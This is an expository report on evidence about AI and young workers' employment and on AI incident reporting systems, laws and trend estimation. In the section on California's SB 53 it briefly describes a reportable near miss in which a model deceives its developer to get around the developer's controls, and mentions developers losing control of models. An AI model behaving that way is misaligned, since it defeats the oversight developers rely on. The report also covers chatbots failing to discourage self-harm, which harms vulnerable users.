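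Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the two groups of occupations were diverging earlier, but they argue that the later fall was not only the end of a pandemic boom in exposed occupations. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth, compared with 2018 and 2019. That gain had disappeared by November 2022, and relative employment has since fallen by about another 17 points. The fall should have stopped once conditions returned to normal, but it has continued for more than three years, including a period when interest rates fell.

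That is good evidence against a simple correction after the pandemic. It is weaker evidence for AI, because remote work also lasted.

### Remote work or AI?

In *The Broken Ladder*, reissued in September 2026, Lambert and Schindler (2026) make the case for remote work with 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025. They measure an occupation's exposure to remote work by the share of its job advertisements that offered it in 2021 and 2022. Their rankings of occupations by this measure and by exposure to AI have a correlation of 0.77.

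When Lambert and Schindler model exposure to AI and exposure to remote work separately, each predicts a similar fall in the junior share of new hires, of around five percentage points more by 2025 in occupations two standard deviations higher on the scale. When they put both into one model, the effect of remote work hardly changes, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and often becomes statistically indistinguishable from zero.

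They also have a plausible explanation, which is that remote work makes it harder to supervise juniors and harder for juniors to learn from experienced colleagues. Firms would then have less reason to hire beginners and more reason to hire people who already know the job. This weakens one of the main arguments for AI as the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reason that a general shock to white-collar work would have hurt older workers too, but remote work, on this account, would mainly hurt the young.

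The economist Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in occupations exposed to remote work, but no consistent harm from exposure to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026). Axios' *The career ladder's disappearing rung* (2026) reports that economists at the New York Fed also think remote work has contributed to young graduates' difficulties, though they think AI may matter more from now on.

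One weakness of Lambert and Schindler's comparison is that the two measures differ in quality. The remote-work measure records what employers actually offered, while the AI measure is a prediction about tasks. When two correlated measures enter the same model, the estimated effect of the more accurate one tends to include some of the other's effect. Lambert and Schindler simulated this and concluded that it could explain their result only if the AI exposure scores were implausibly inaccurate. But they assumed random errors, and the errors in these scores may well be systematic. The scores date from 2023, before AI agents were common, so they may understate exposure most in the occupations where agents have since become useful.

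Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran their own checks on the ADP data. The table gives the change in young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed, from November 2022 to June 2026. I computed the ranges from their standard errors.

| Adjusting for | Relative change, ages 22–25 | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
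| Remote work | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Remote work explains little of the gap, which also appears in occupations that people can't do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data. Lambert and Schindler use online profiles and a data company's labels for seniority, while the payroll files record age.

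Adjusting for education halves the estimate. If something else hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the smaller estimate is the better one. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. The data can't easily separate these explanations, because graduates make up no more than 35 percent of workers in any of the least exposed occupations. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski and Lee, 2025, since extended to 2026) uses household survey data and finds that employment of workers under 30 fell by about 9 percent in the most exposed quarter of occupations. It fell by about 15 percent among young workers without a degree, which a problem confined to graduates wouldn't explain.

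The size of the gap also depends on which workers the data cover. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed young workers fell behind the least exposed by 13 points in the ADP data, but by only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey of households. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services but diverge in education, health and public administration. The 19 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate for the whole country. Employment in exposed jobs can also decline relative to other jobs without falling in absolute terms. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds a relative decline of similar size in the CPS, yet the number of young people employed in exposed jobs hardly changed.

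Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young workers' employment fell most in occupations where Claude users tend to hand over whole tasks. They find no such link where users tend to work together with AI. This is the best evidence that AI plays some part in the decline, since remote work doesn't obviously explain the difference, but it relies on Anthropic's automation labels, which are flawed.

In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. This is evidence against AI replacing juniors, because firms that promote it should then have cut back more. In the United States, however, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found a sharper fall in junior employment at firms that adopted AI. On present evidence, young people are having more trouble getting into occupations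 exposed to AI, and AI could account for anywhere from very little to most of that trouble.

### Counting the layoffs that companies blame on AI

A simpler method is to use the reasons companies give for cutting jobs. *AI Layoffs by Company* (2026), a tracker from the business website Founder Reports, reports that US companies cited AI for 54,836 layoffs in 2025, roughly 5 percent of announced cuts. In June 2026, AI was the most common reason companies gave, cited for about 14,200 of 45,849 cuts (31 percent). That is about a quarter of the layoffs attributed to AI in all of 2025.

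Either AI is replacing many more people, or companies have become more likely to give it as an explanation. Investors may react better to news of automation than to news of weak sales. The tracker also reports that nearly six in ten companies admit to blaming AI for layoffs or slower hiring when the real reason is financial. Even a few such companies are enough to make the count useless as a measure of automation.

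A company's explanation for layoffs can be ambiguous even when it is honest. In October 2025 the online education company Chegg announced that it would cut 45 percent of its workforce, citing both AI and a loss of traffic from Google, CBS News reported. Chegg's problem was at least partly that students could get answers elsewhere, so AI may have eliminated jobs there without doing any of the work of the people who lost them. Other companies may cut staff for a different reason, to pay for AI.

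Layoff counts also miss reductions in hiring. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI had reduced US payroll growth by roughly 16,000 jobs a month over a year, according to CBS News. That comes to about 190,000 jobs, more than three times the layoffs that companies blamed on AI in 2025. The estimate comes from a model and has the problems of any exposure comparison, but it accounts for jobs that were never created. Goldman also found that companies that discussed AI in connection with their workforce had cut job openings more sharply than others, Fortune (2025) reported. But those companies may have done both simply because they wanted to save money.

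### Jobs that companies never create

Interviews can reveal decisions that leave no record. For *Working with AI* (2026), published on 23 November, Anthropic's economists held 66 interviews at 58 businesses that use Claude, and heard of few layoffs but a good deal of reduced hiring. Neely (2026) reports in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that two thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, while only two companies described someone losing a job because their position had been eliminated. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without the extra staff they would once have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned.

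One company cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 percent after it began using an AI agent to check documents against its rules. No official source would record that cut. If a firm with 100 employees plans to grow to 120 but stops at 105, payroll data show the five jobs it added but not the 15 it planned and didn't add.

*AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) adds that contractors, especially offshore ones, were the first to lose work. Contractors aren't on the client's payroll, and offshore ones don't appear in US employment statistics.

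The change appears in hiring in both the interviews and the payroll data. The interviews can't show how common it is, because Anthropic chose the companies for variety and all of them were its customers. Customers talking to the company that sold them an AI system may also attribute to AI a hiring freeze they would have imposed anyway. The interviews do suggest a mechanism, which a survey could test by asking a representative sample of firms how many people they had planned to hire and how many they hired.

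Anthropic's workforce is an extreme case. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior positions have become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. By August 2026, the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee.

### When more use doesn't mean more benefit

Output is as hard to link to AI as jobs are. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same Anthropic employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. The increase can't be explained by adopters having been better workers to begin with, but people may adopt a new tool when they have more work to do, which could itself raise their output. Higher output also isn't always more valuable. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

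The timing of a study can change its result. Goldschlag cites an analysis of US manufacturers in which AI at first reduced labour productivity and later raised it, presumably because firms had to reorganise before they could benefit. A study that ended after the first year would have found only the reduction. National figures respond even more slowly. As of May 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw no evidence of an AI-driven transformation in seven of the twelve economic indicators it tracks, mild evidence in three and strong evidence in two. One of those two, the share of income that goes to owners of capital, was rising long before generative AI.

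Education allows a cleaner test, because schools can assign a tool at random and then set an exam. Three randomised trials of AI tutors reported very different results in 2026. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* found that eight weeks of teacher-led work with Google's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile. In 18 Tennessee middle schools, Oreopoulos and Low found in *One Click Away* that Khan Academy's exercises brought similarly small gains with or without an AI tutor, and that students seldom used the tutor. At a US university, Liu and colleagues found in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 36th percentile.

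Usage records alone would have been misleading in the university trial, because every session would have counted as adoption whether or not the student learned anything. In Tennessee, usage records were essential because they showed that the small gains were weak evidence of what the tutor could do for students who used it. An evaluator therefore needs both usage records and measures of learning. The Sierra Leone result came from teacher-led lessons, so it doesn't predict results for pupils who use a chatbot alone.

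### Better records

Much of the dispute over young workers persists because no US source records age, occupation, employer and AI use together. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal would be frequent data on every worker's age and occupation. States already collect most of this in employers' quarterly earnings reports for unemployment insurance, the source of the Quarterly Workforce Indicators. But the indicators don't include occupation, so researchers have to measure AI exposure by industry, which groups a hospital's billing clerks with its surgeons.

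Records of unemployment benefit claims include occupation, which is why Frank and colleagues could use them. Officials therefore know something about the occupations of people who lose jobs, but not of those who keep them or get hired. Adding an occupation code to the quarterly earnings reports would fill that gap, but it would also create work for employers and produce some unreliable data at first. Even ADP, a payroll company, lacks job titles for roughly 30 percent of the workers in the Stanford sample.

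Occupation codes would make exposure comparisons more precise, but they wouldn't show who uses AI. The Census Bureau could connect AI use to hiring by linking firms' answers in the Business Trends and Outlook Survey to the same firms' hiring records. Its latest AI supplement drew enough responses to compare the hiring of young workers at firms that adopted AI with hiring at similar firms that didn't. Researchers can't make this comparison with ADP's data because the firms are anonymous. Humlum and Vestergaard could make it in Denmark because they linked surveys on AI to official employment records. AI companies could add detail to yes-or-no survey answers about AI use by voluntarily sharing how much each business customer uses their models.

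Even with linked records, comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't could give the wrong answer. Growing firms may adopt AI sooner, which would hide any job losses it causes. A firm may also stop hiring a year before it adopts AI because it expects AI to do the work. And if an adopter takes customers from a rival, the rival's job losses would make AI's effect on jobs look better than it is. Random assignment avoids the first two problems, and an employer that introduces AI in stages can do this with little extra effort by drawing lots to decide which teams go first.

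Some members of Congress want employers to report the effects directly. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor each quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many positions they had left unfilled. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act puts more weight on the government's own statistics and research. Goldschlag counts two bills that would bring this work together in an AI Workforce Research Hub, as would the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse.

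The Clarity Act's question about unfilled positions is its best feature, since the interviews and the payroll data both find the change there. But the answers to it would also be the least reliable. A layoff involves a named person and a date, whereas a position that was never advertised may only have been something a manager considered. Companies would also have reasons to overstate the number to impress investors or understate it to avoid bad publicity, and an inspector could hardly prove them wrong.

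A reporting law could avoid this by asking employers only for facts they know, not for the reasons employment changed. They would report how many people they hired and lost in each occupation, and when they gave teams in that occupation an AI system. Researchers could then compare teams and firms to estimate how much of the change was due to AI.

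## Collecting reports of AI incidents

Most harm that AI causes leaves no official record. Researchers usually learn of it after a victim, a lawyer or a journalist makes it public and someone adds it to a database. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes one such case. A facial recognition match linked a man who lived in Atlanta to the theft of expensive handbags in Louisiana. He spent ten days in jail and lost thousands of dollars before investigators noticed a mole that distinguished him from the real suspect.

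### From an event to an entry

For a case like this to reach a database, somebody first has to find out that AI played a part. The arrested man may know only that the police have the wrong person. Then a journalist has to write about the case, or someone who knows about it has to submit a report. An editor or a program checks whether it fits the database's definition of an incident and whether the database already has it. A new incident gets a number, a date, a summary and links to the coverage. The last step is usually to label the kind of harm, the industry or the cause of the failure.

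The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database and relies on people for most of the work. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide what to include. They accept any report alleging that an AI system was involved in harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. Because an allegation is enough, they can publish a case before a court or regulator has ruled on it.

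The database has several classification schemes. One has 70 fields and sorts incidents by harm. Another has 18 fields and covers the system's purpose, its technology and the technical cause of the failure. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody has applied any of the schemes to the whole database. A chart of its incidents by cause therefore covers only the labelled entries.

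The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor gathers its entries automatically by searching the news in real time, according to *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025). It uses outlets that the OECD considers reputable and chooses by their web traffic. The paper also describes a plan to let outsiders submit reports. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, collected 7,027 entries from the monitor and 1,200 from the AI Incident Database. This difference may not reflect how much harm each one finds, since the two use different definitions and either may list an event twice.

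The AI Incident Database is usually the better source for studying a single case because a person has reviewed each entry. The monitor is more useful for seeing quickly what the press is covering. If only a small local newspaper reported an arrest, the monitor might miss it, but a volunteer could still submit it to the database.

### The OECD's definitions and form

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these harms:

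- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

If the police had checked where the man was on the day of the theft and left him alone, the false match would have been only a hazard, because it could plausibly have led to one of these harms but didn't. The word "indirectly" is also needed for the definition to cover this case, because the police made the arrest, not the software.

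To design a common reporting form, Perset and colleagues gathered 88 criteria from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 others, for a total of 29. Seven are mandatory. A researcher who had read about the arrest could fill them in like this:

| Mandatory field | Entry |
|---|---|
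| Title | Man jailed after false facial recognition match |
| Description | A match wrongly linked a man living in Atlanta to a handbag theft in Louisiana. He spent ten days in jail and lost thousands of dollars. |
| How the AI system relates to the incident | Contributing factor; overreliance and intentional misuse (police relied on the match) |
| Submitter | Researcher, with contact details; knows of the case from published accounts |
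| Supporting material | Link to the OECD's account |
| Severity | Serious incident |
| Type of harm | Human or fundamental rights; economic; psychological |

Several of these answers are debatable. Someone else might choose "direct cause", since without the match the police may have had no reason to suspect this man. The form also treats "overreliance and intentional misuse" as a single option, which would fit another of the OECD's cases, in which fraudsters used deepfakes of Brad Pitt to take €830,000 from a woman. Readers would need the submitter's own explanation to learn that one case involved too much trust in a machine and the other a crime.

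In the OECD's form for reporting AI incidents, the date, the country, the name of the system and the company behind it are optional. This makes it easier for victims to report, but even when every mandatory field is filled in, it could be unclear whether two reports describe the same incident or whether one product keeps failing. The OECD allows other organisations to make more fields mandatory, so they could require these four and accept "unknown" as an answer.

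### Seven design choices

Anyone setting up a reporting system also has to choose who should fill in the form and what happens afterwards. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examined reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, rail and healthcare, and identified seven such choices.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning how to prevent harm; holding someone accountable |
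| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, third parties, companies, their employees or governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| How far the risk has developed | A flaw in a system; a flaw exposed to real conditions; a near miss; actual harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or compulsory |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| Action after a report | Sharing information, disclosing it, an audit or regulatory action |

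The goal of an incident reporting system limits the other choices in its design. An agency that wants to learn from mistakes needs people to admit them, and people are less likely to do that if the agency can fine them. Wei and Heim found few systems that pursue both learning and accountability, and they suggest that governments may need a separate system for each.

Mandatory reporting can change how companies behave. In one study that Wei and Heim cite, complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1 percent where states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general, possibly because companies became more careful. The wording of the requirement also matters. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there didn't report breaches even when thieves had also stolen the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent in states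 that closed this loophole.

Legal duties to report incidents usually cover only severe harm, but many useful warnings come from events that hurt nobody. In one hospital study, 82 percent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. Most industries collect reports of near misses through voluntary systems. The best known is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it, while the Federal Aviation Administration regulates the industry. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and with some exceptions the regulator can't use them to punish anyone.

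A similar system for the railways, also run by NASA, attracted only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies. AI companies may well respond more like the railroads than the airlines. Wei and Heim point out that AI companies compete with one another and have been reluctant to share technical information. Some aviation programmes also rely on labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

People can report openly, confidentially or anonymously. Open reports make it easier to investigate and to hold someone responsible, but fear of reprisals deters many people from making them. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts couldn't obtain the reports. Anonymity reduces the fear of reprisals but doesn't remove it, and it can make follow-up questions impossible. Confidential reporting, in which the recipient knows who made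 the report but protects their identity, is often a good compromise for employees. It protects companies less, because a regulator has to know whose product to inspect.

In the Louisiana case, the investigators who relied on the match probably knew the most about what went wrong, but they also had the most to lose by reporting it. The software company may not have known about the arrest, so a reporting duty that applied only to the company would have worked only if the police had told it.

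For consumer products, a government hotline alone would miss most complaints. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which consumers took product problems to the retailer or service provider 81 percent of the time and to a government agency 10 percent of the time. For a chatbot, the service provider is usually the AI company, so the company needs to recognise possible incidents among the complaints it receives and pass them on.

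### Who has to report by law

The EU, California and New York have all passed laws that require some AI companies to report incidents.

| Duty | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | What becomes public | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No duty to publish reports | Formally applies, but probably binds nobody yet |
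| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's developer | The European Commission's AI Office | Without undue delay | No duty to publish reports | In force since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | In force since January 2026 |
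| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Annual report by that office | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act sets the broadest reporting duty, which applies to high-risk systems. It covers incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. It doesn't cover near misses. The provider has to report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than the deadlines in the table. It may send an incomplete report first. It then has to investigate, and it can't alter the system in a way that might obscure the cause without first telling the authorities.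 The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures.

The reporting duty in Article 73 of the EU AI Act still appears to follow the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and the duty cannot apply to any system until those rules start. Under the Act's *Article 113*, as amended, they start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and hiring. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they start in August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

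Orrick adds that systems already on the market by the start date are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If a European police force made the same mistake with facial recognition software it already owns, the provider might not have to report it before then.

The duty for general-purpose models took effect earlier because it belongs to a different chapter of the Act. Under the amended text, published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), only the Commission can enforce this duty. The text also allows anyone with reason to believe that a company has broken the Act to complain to a national authority, and it gives whistleblowers legal protection.

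California's law covers a much narrower set of events. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve actual harm:

- death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model.

The fourth is a near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The developer must report this if it happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. New York adopted California's definition. An earlier version of New York's law set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

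Neither state's law would cover the wrongful arrest or the Brad Pitt scam. Even when a company has to report an incident, the public will see little more than summaries, because California exempts the reports from its public records law. Researchers who want to study individual cases will still depend on the press.

Reports from different systems will also be hard to combine. The European Commission (2025) said in draft guidance that it wanted to align its incident monitoring with the OECD's wherever possible, but Sidhu and colleagues found that the forms still differ. The Commission's template identifies the product in detail, down to the software version, but focuses on users when describing who was harmed. The man in Louisiana wasn't a user of the facial recognition system, so the OECD's broader list of affected groups suits his case better.

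The Commission's template also has a field for the incident's end date but doesn't define "end date". In the Louisiana case, it could be the day the man left jail, the day he recovered his money or the day someone fixed the software. Sidhu and colleagues consider the most important gap in the field to be the lack of standard requirements for monitoring and reporting, and they propose their own template.

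### Why the AI Incident Database has reached an impasse

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018. Aviation and nuclear power had become safer by keeping systematic records of their failures, while AI companies were repeating one another's mistakes. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) reports that the OECD drew on the database for its reporting framework, which prompted the standards bodies ETSI and ISO to start work on incident standards. It also reports that the Guardian relied on the project's analysis for its story that deepfake fraud had reached an "industrial scale".

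McGregor expected the database to be one of many, with companies and governments also collecting incident reports and everyone sharing them. Eight years later, this hasn't happened as McGregor hoped. Wei and Heim note that most of the database's top contributors come from civil society.

McGregor attributes the companies' behavior to legal liability. A victim who sues for damages has to prove harm, and a company's honest account of what went wrong could be strong evidence. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and plaintiffs in roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits were waiting for the result. Many companies do collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without describing anything as a harm.

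Governments face a political obstacle to collecting reports of AI incidents. Records of harm could expose powerful companies to lawsuits, so those companies have reason to oppose collecting them. Governments have coordinated reports of security flaws for decades. Those reports are less contentious because both companies and the public benefit when someone finds and fixes a flaw.

McGregor recommends that companies collect incidents internally and that their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. McGregor also recommends that governments start with AI security incidents and expand to other harms once they have the capacity, and sees promise in H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026. The bill would define terms such as hazard, failure and misuse, and would begin with voluntary reporting.

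This is politically realistic, but it would give the public little new information about harm. Reports that stay inside a company could make its products safer, but nobody outside the company could learn from those reports. Involving lawyers might also make it harder for an injured person to obtain the evidence. Starting with security would leave out the Louisiana arrest, because nobody had attacked the facial recognition system.

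Legislators could borrow more from aviation by preventing courts and regulators from using voluntary reports of near misses against the people who submit them. This would have little effect on victims' rights, because near misses harm no one and people harmed in other incidents could still sue. It would also remove part of the legal risk that McGregor describes. The railways' experience suggests that companies might still need another reason to take part.

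### What public cases reveal about companies

Because companies share so little, research on how they handle incidents relies mostly on cases that became public. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) selected 480 cases from the AI Incident Database. Journalists, users, regulators and other outsiders had detected 95 percent of them, and internal monitoring had detected the other 24. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that the database probably under-represents problems that companies find and fix before anyone else notices. The share of all incidents that companies detect themselves could therefore be much higher than 5 percent.

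They also report that 77.1 percent of the cases showed no evidence of the monitoring that the EU AI Act requires after a system's release. This figure doesn't measure how many companies broke the law, because the requirement didn't yet apply when most of these incidents happened, and the evidence came from an automated keyword search of published reports, which often don't mention a company's monitoring.

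In Mumtaz and colleagues' most striking result, 87.5 percent of incidents detected by internal monitoring at least partly met the EU requirement, compared with 5.3 percent of the others. They see this as a sign that monitoring leads to better compliance, but warn that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general. A more basic problem is that they judged whether a company had monitoring partly by how the incident had come to light, so their method produces much of the gap.

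Popchanovska and colleagues studied what happened after incidents became public. They took one news article for each of 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and another public collection, the AIAAIC Repository. A language model found at least one response, such as an apology, a lawsuit or a product restriction, in 6,902 of the articles. They classified nearly all of these articles using a list of 32 kinds of response, nine of which they had added to an existing list from MIT. The additions included court action, compensation and denial. In each collection, between 77 and 81 percent of the classified entries involved at least one of the nine. MIT had drawn its list from published frameworks for managing AI risk, which evidently leave out much of what happens once a case reaches the news.

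Denial accounted for 288 of roughly 24,000 labels, or 1.2 percent. The label applies only when a company openly rejects responsibility or an article reports that the company avoided the issue, so the count may miss companies that say nothing.

News coverage distorts the other results in a similar way. Fines and lawsuits are public, but companies usually don't announce when they retrain a model or change its monitoring. For each incident in the AI Incident Database, the researchers used the first linked report, which may have appeared before any fix or settlement.

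Articles also report promises that companies may never keep. A second language model checked 375 of the extracted responses against the articles and judged 86.7 percent faithful. Most of the others left out a qualification or who made the claim, so the data could present a company's account of its own actions as fact.

Company records suggest that internal detection is much more common than public cases imply. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3 percent of incidents, so automated monitors caught about 62 percent. Many of these were presumably outages and other technical faults, which monitors are good at detecting. The Louisiana error would have been harder for a monitor to detect, because a false match can look just like a correct one until someone checks the man's identity.

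## Reading trends from incident counts

When a company installs a monitor that catches faults nobody used to notice, its incident count rises although its product hasn't changed. The count also rises when more people use the product. Any total of reported incidents is three quantities multiplied together:

reported incidents = harm per unit of use × amount of use × chance that someone reports an incident

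Suppose a database receives 100 reports about a type of AI product in one year and 180 in the next. Over the same period, use of the product doubles, and the chance that someone reports an incident rises from 5 to 6 percent. That means there were 100 / 0.05 = 2,000 incidents in the first year and 180 / 0.06 = 3,000 in the second. Reports rose by 80 percent, but incidents rose by only half, and because use doubled, incidents per unit of use fell by a quarter.

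The chance that an incident is reported is usually a guess. The table keeps it at 5 percent in the first year and varies it in the second.

| Reporting chance, second year | Incidents, second year | Change in incidents | Change in harm per unit of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4,500 | +125% | +12.5% |
| 4.5% | 4,000 | +100% | None |
| 5% | 3,600 | +80% | −10% |
| 6% | 3,000 | +50% | −25% |
| 9% | 2,000 | None | −50% |

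An analyst who can't tell whether 4 or 6 percent of incidents were reported can't tell whether the product became safer. But reporting rates affect the trend only through the ratio between the two years, so a rise from 50 to 60 percent would have the same effect as a rise from 5 to 6. An analyst can be badly wrong about how many incidents go unreported and still get the trend right, as long as people's readiness to report stays the same.

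### How press attention changes the count

People's readiness to report AI incidents probably changes over time. Mengesha and colleagues list six stages between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, keep a record and tell an outsider. The database then has to pick up the report and accept it as an incident. If 60 percent of the incidents that reach each stage pass it, 4.7 percent end up in the database. Raising the pass rate to 62 percent at every stage increases that share to 5.7 percent, so the count rises by about a fifth with no change in harm.

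A famous case can affect several stages of reporting at once, because families check old chat logs and reporters look for similar stories. It can also produce duplicate records. The OECD's monitor groups articles about one event only within a four-day window, so a death, the resulting lawsuit and the settlement may be counted as three incidents. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Matches rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After removing duplicates and general trend stories, they were left with one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

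The AI Incident Database has a different problem, because one entry can cover thousands of people. A language model's count of harms from entries on the same question rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two entries about broad patterns, one based on a statement by OpenAI, accounted for almost all the increase.

### Sorting trends by harm and exposure

In 2026, two overlapping teams from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce published methods for correcting incident counts. Mengesha and colleagues estimate the number of harms and the exposure, meaning the opportunities for harm, in each of two periods. They use direct measurements if any exist, then combinations of indirect ones, then experts' ranges. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, they decline to give an estimate. Dividing harm by exposure gives a rate, and the two trends together give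 a category:

| | Harm per exposure rising | Harm per exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Exposure falling** | Concentrating | Receding |

A trend whose direction they can't establish is "unclassifiable".

Their main example is how often chatbots encourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fail to discourage them, when US users seek support. They estimate from ChatGPT's user numbers and share of web traffic that weekly US users of all chatbots grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share to every chatbot gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

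They then use OpenAI's own tests to estimate the share of bad answers at 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October. This gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The category is "mitigating" because the share of relevant conversations that went badly fell from 60 percent to about a third, even though the number of harmful conversations rose by two thirds.

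The user numbers hardly affect that fall, because they are used to calculate both the harm and the exposure. The fall depends almost entirely on OpenAI's grades for its own models, which the calculation applies to every other company's chatbots. If ChatGPT handled 65 percent of the conversations in 2025 and its rivals hadn't improved, the bad share would still have fallen, but much less, to about 43 percent. An average can also improve while things get worse for one group. Many of the best-known deaths involved teenagers, and Character.AI, a companion app popular with them, grew from 28 to 45 million monthly users. Mengesha and colleagues suggest analysing such groups separately.

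To allow for uncertainty, they assume that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then simulate many combinations. The result is 59 percent for "mitigating", 32 percent for "unclassifiable" and 10 percent for "escalating". The method moves weight to "unclassifiable" when the simulations differ on whether the rate rose or fell, so these percentages aren't ordinary probabilities. Without that step, their formula gives roughly an 82 percent chance that the rate fell.

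They leave several of their other examples uncategorized. For wrongful arrests like the one in Louisiana, public sources document a handful of cases a year. Seven federal agencies had run about 60,000 facial recognition searches by April 2023, but nobody keeps a full count of searches by state and local police, who run most of the searches.

Deepfake investment scams are no easier to classify. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of every kind rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but the FBI didn't count those that mentioned AI separately until 2025. Older surveys suggest that fewer than 5 percent of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or the Better Business Bureau. The number of attempts is also unknown, since criminals don't disclose their failed attempts.

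### Phases borrowed from epidemics

During the COVID-19 pandemic, health agencies often had to act on unreliable case counts, so they used broad phases such as acceleration and decline. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, propose six phases for AI incidents:

1. no evidenced occurrence;
2. rare occurrence;
3. rapid expansion;
4. endemic and unmitigated;
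5. endemic and mitigated;
6. rare and mitigated.

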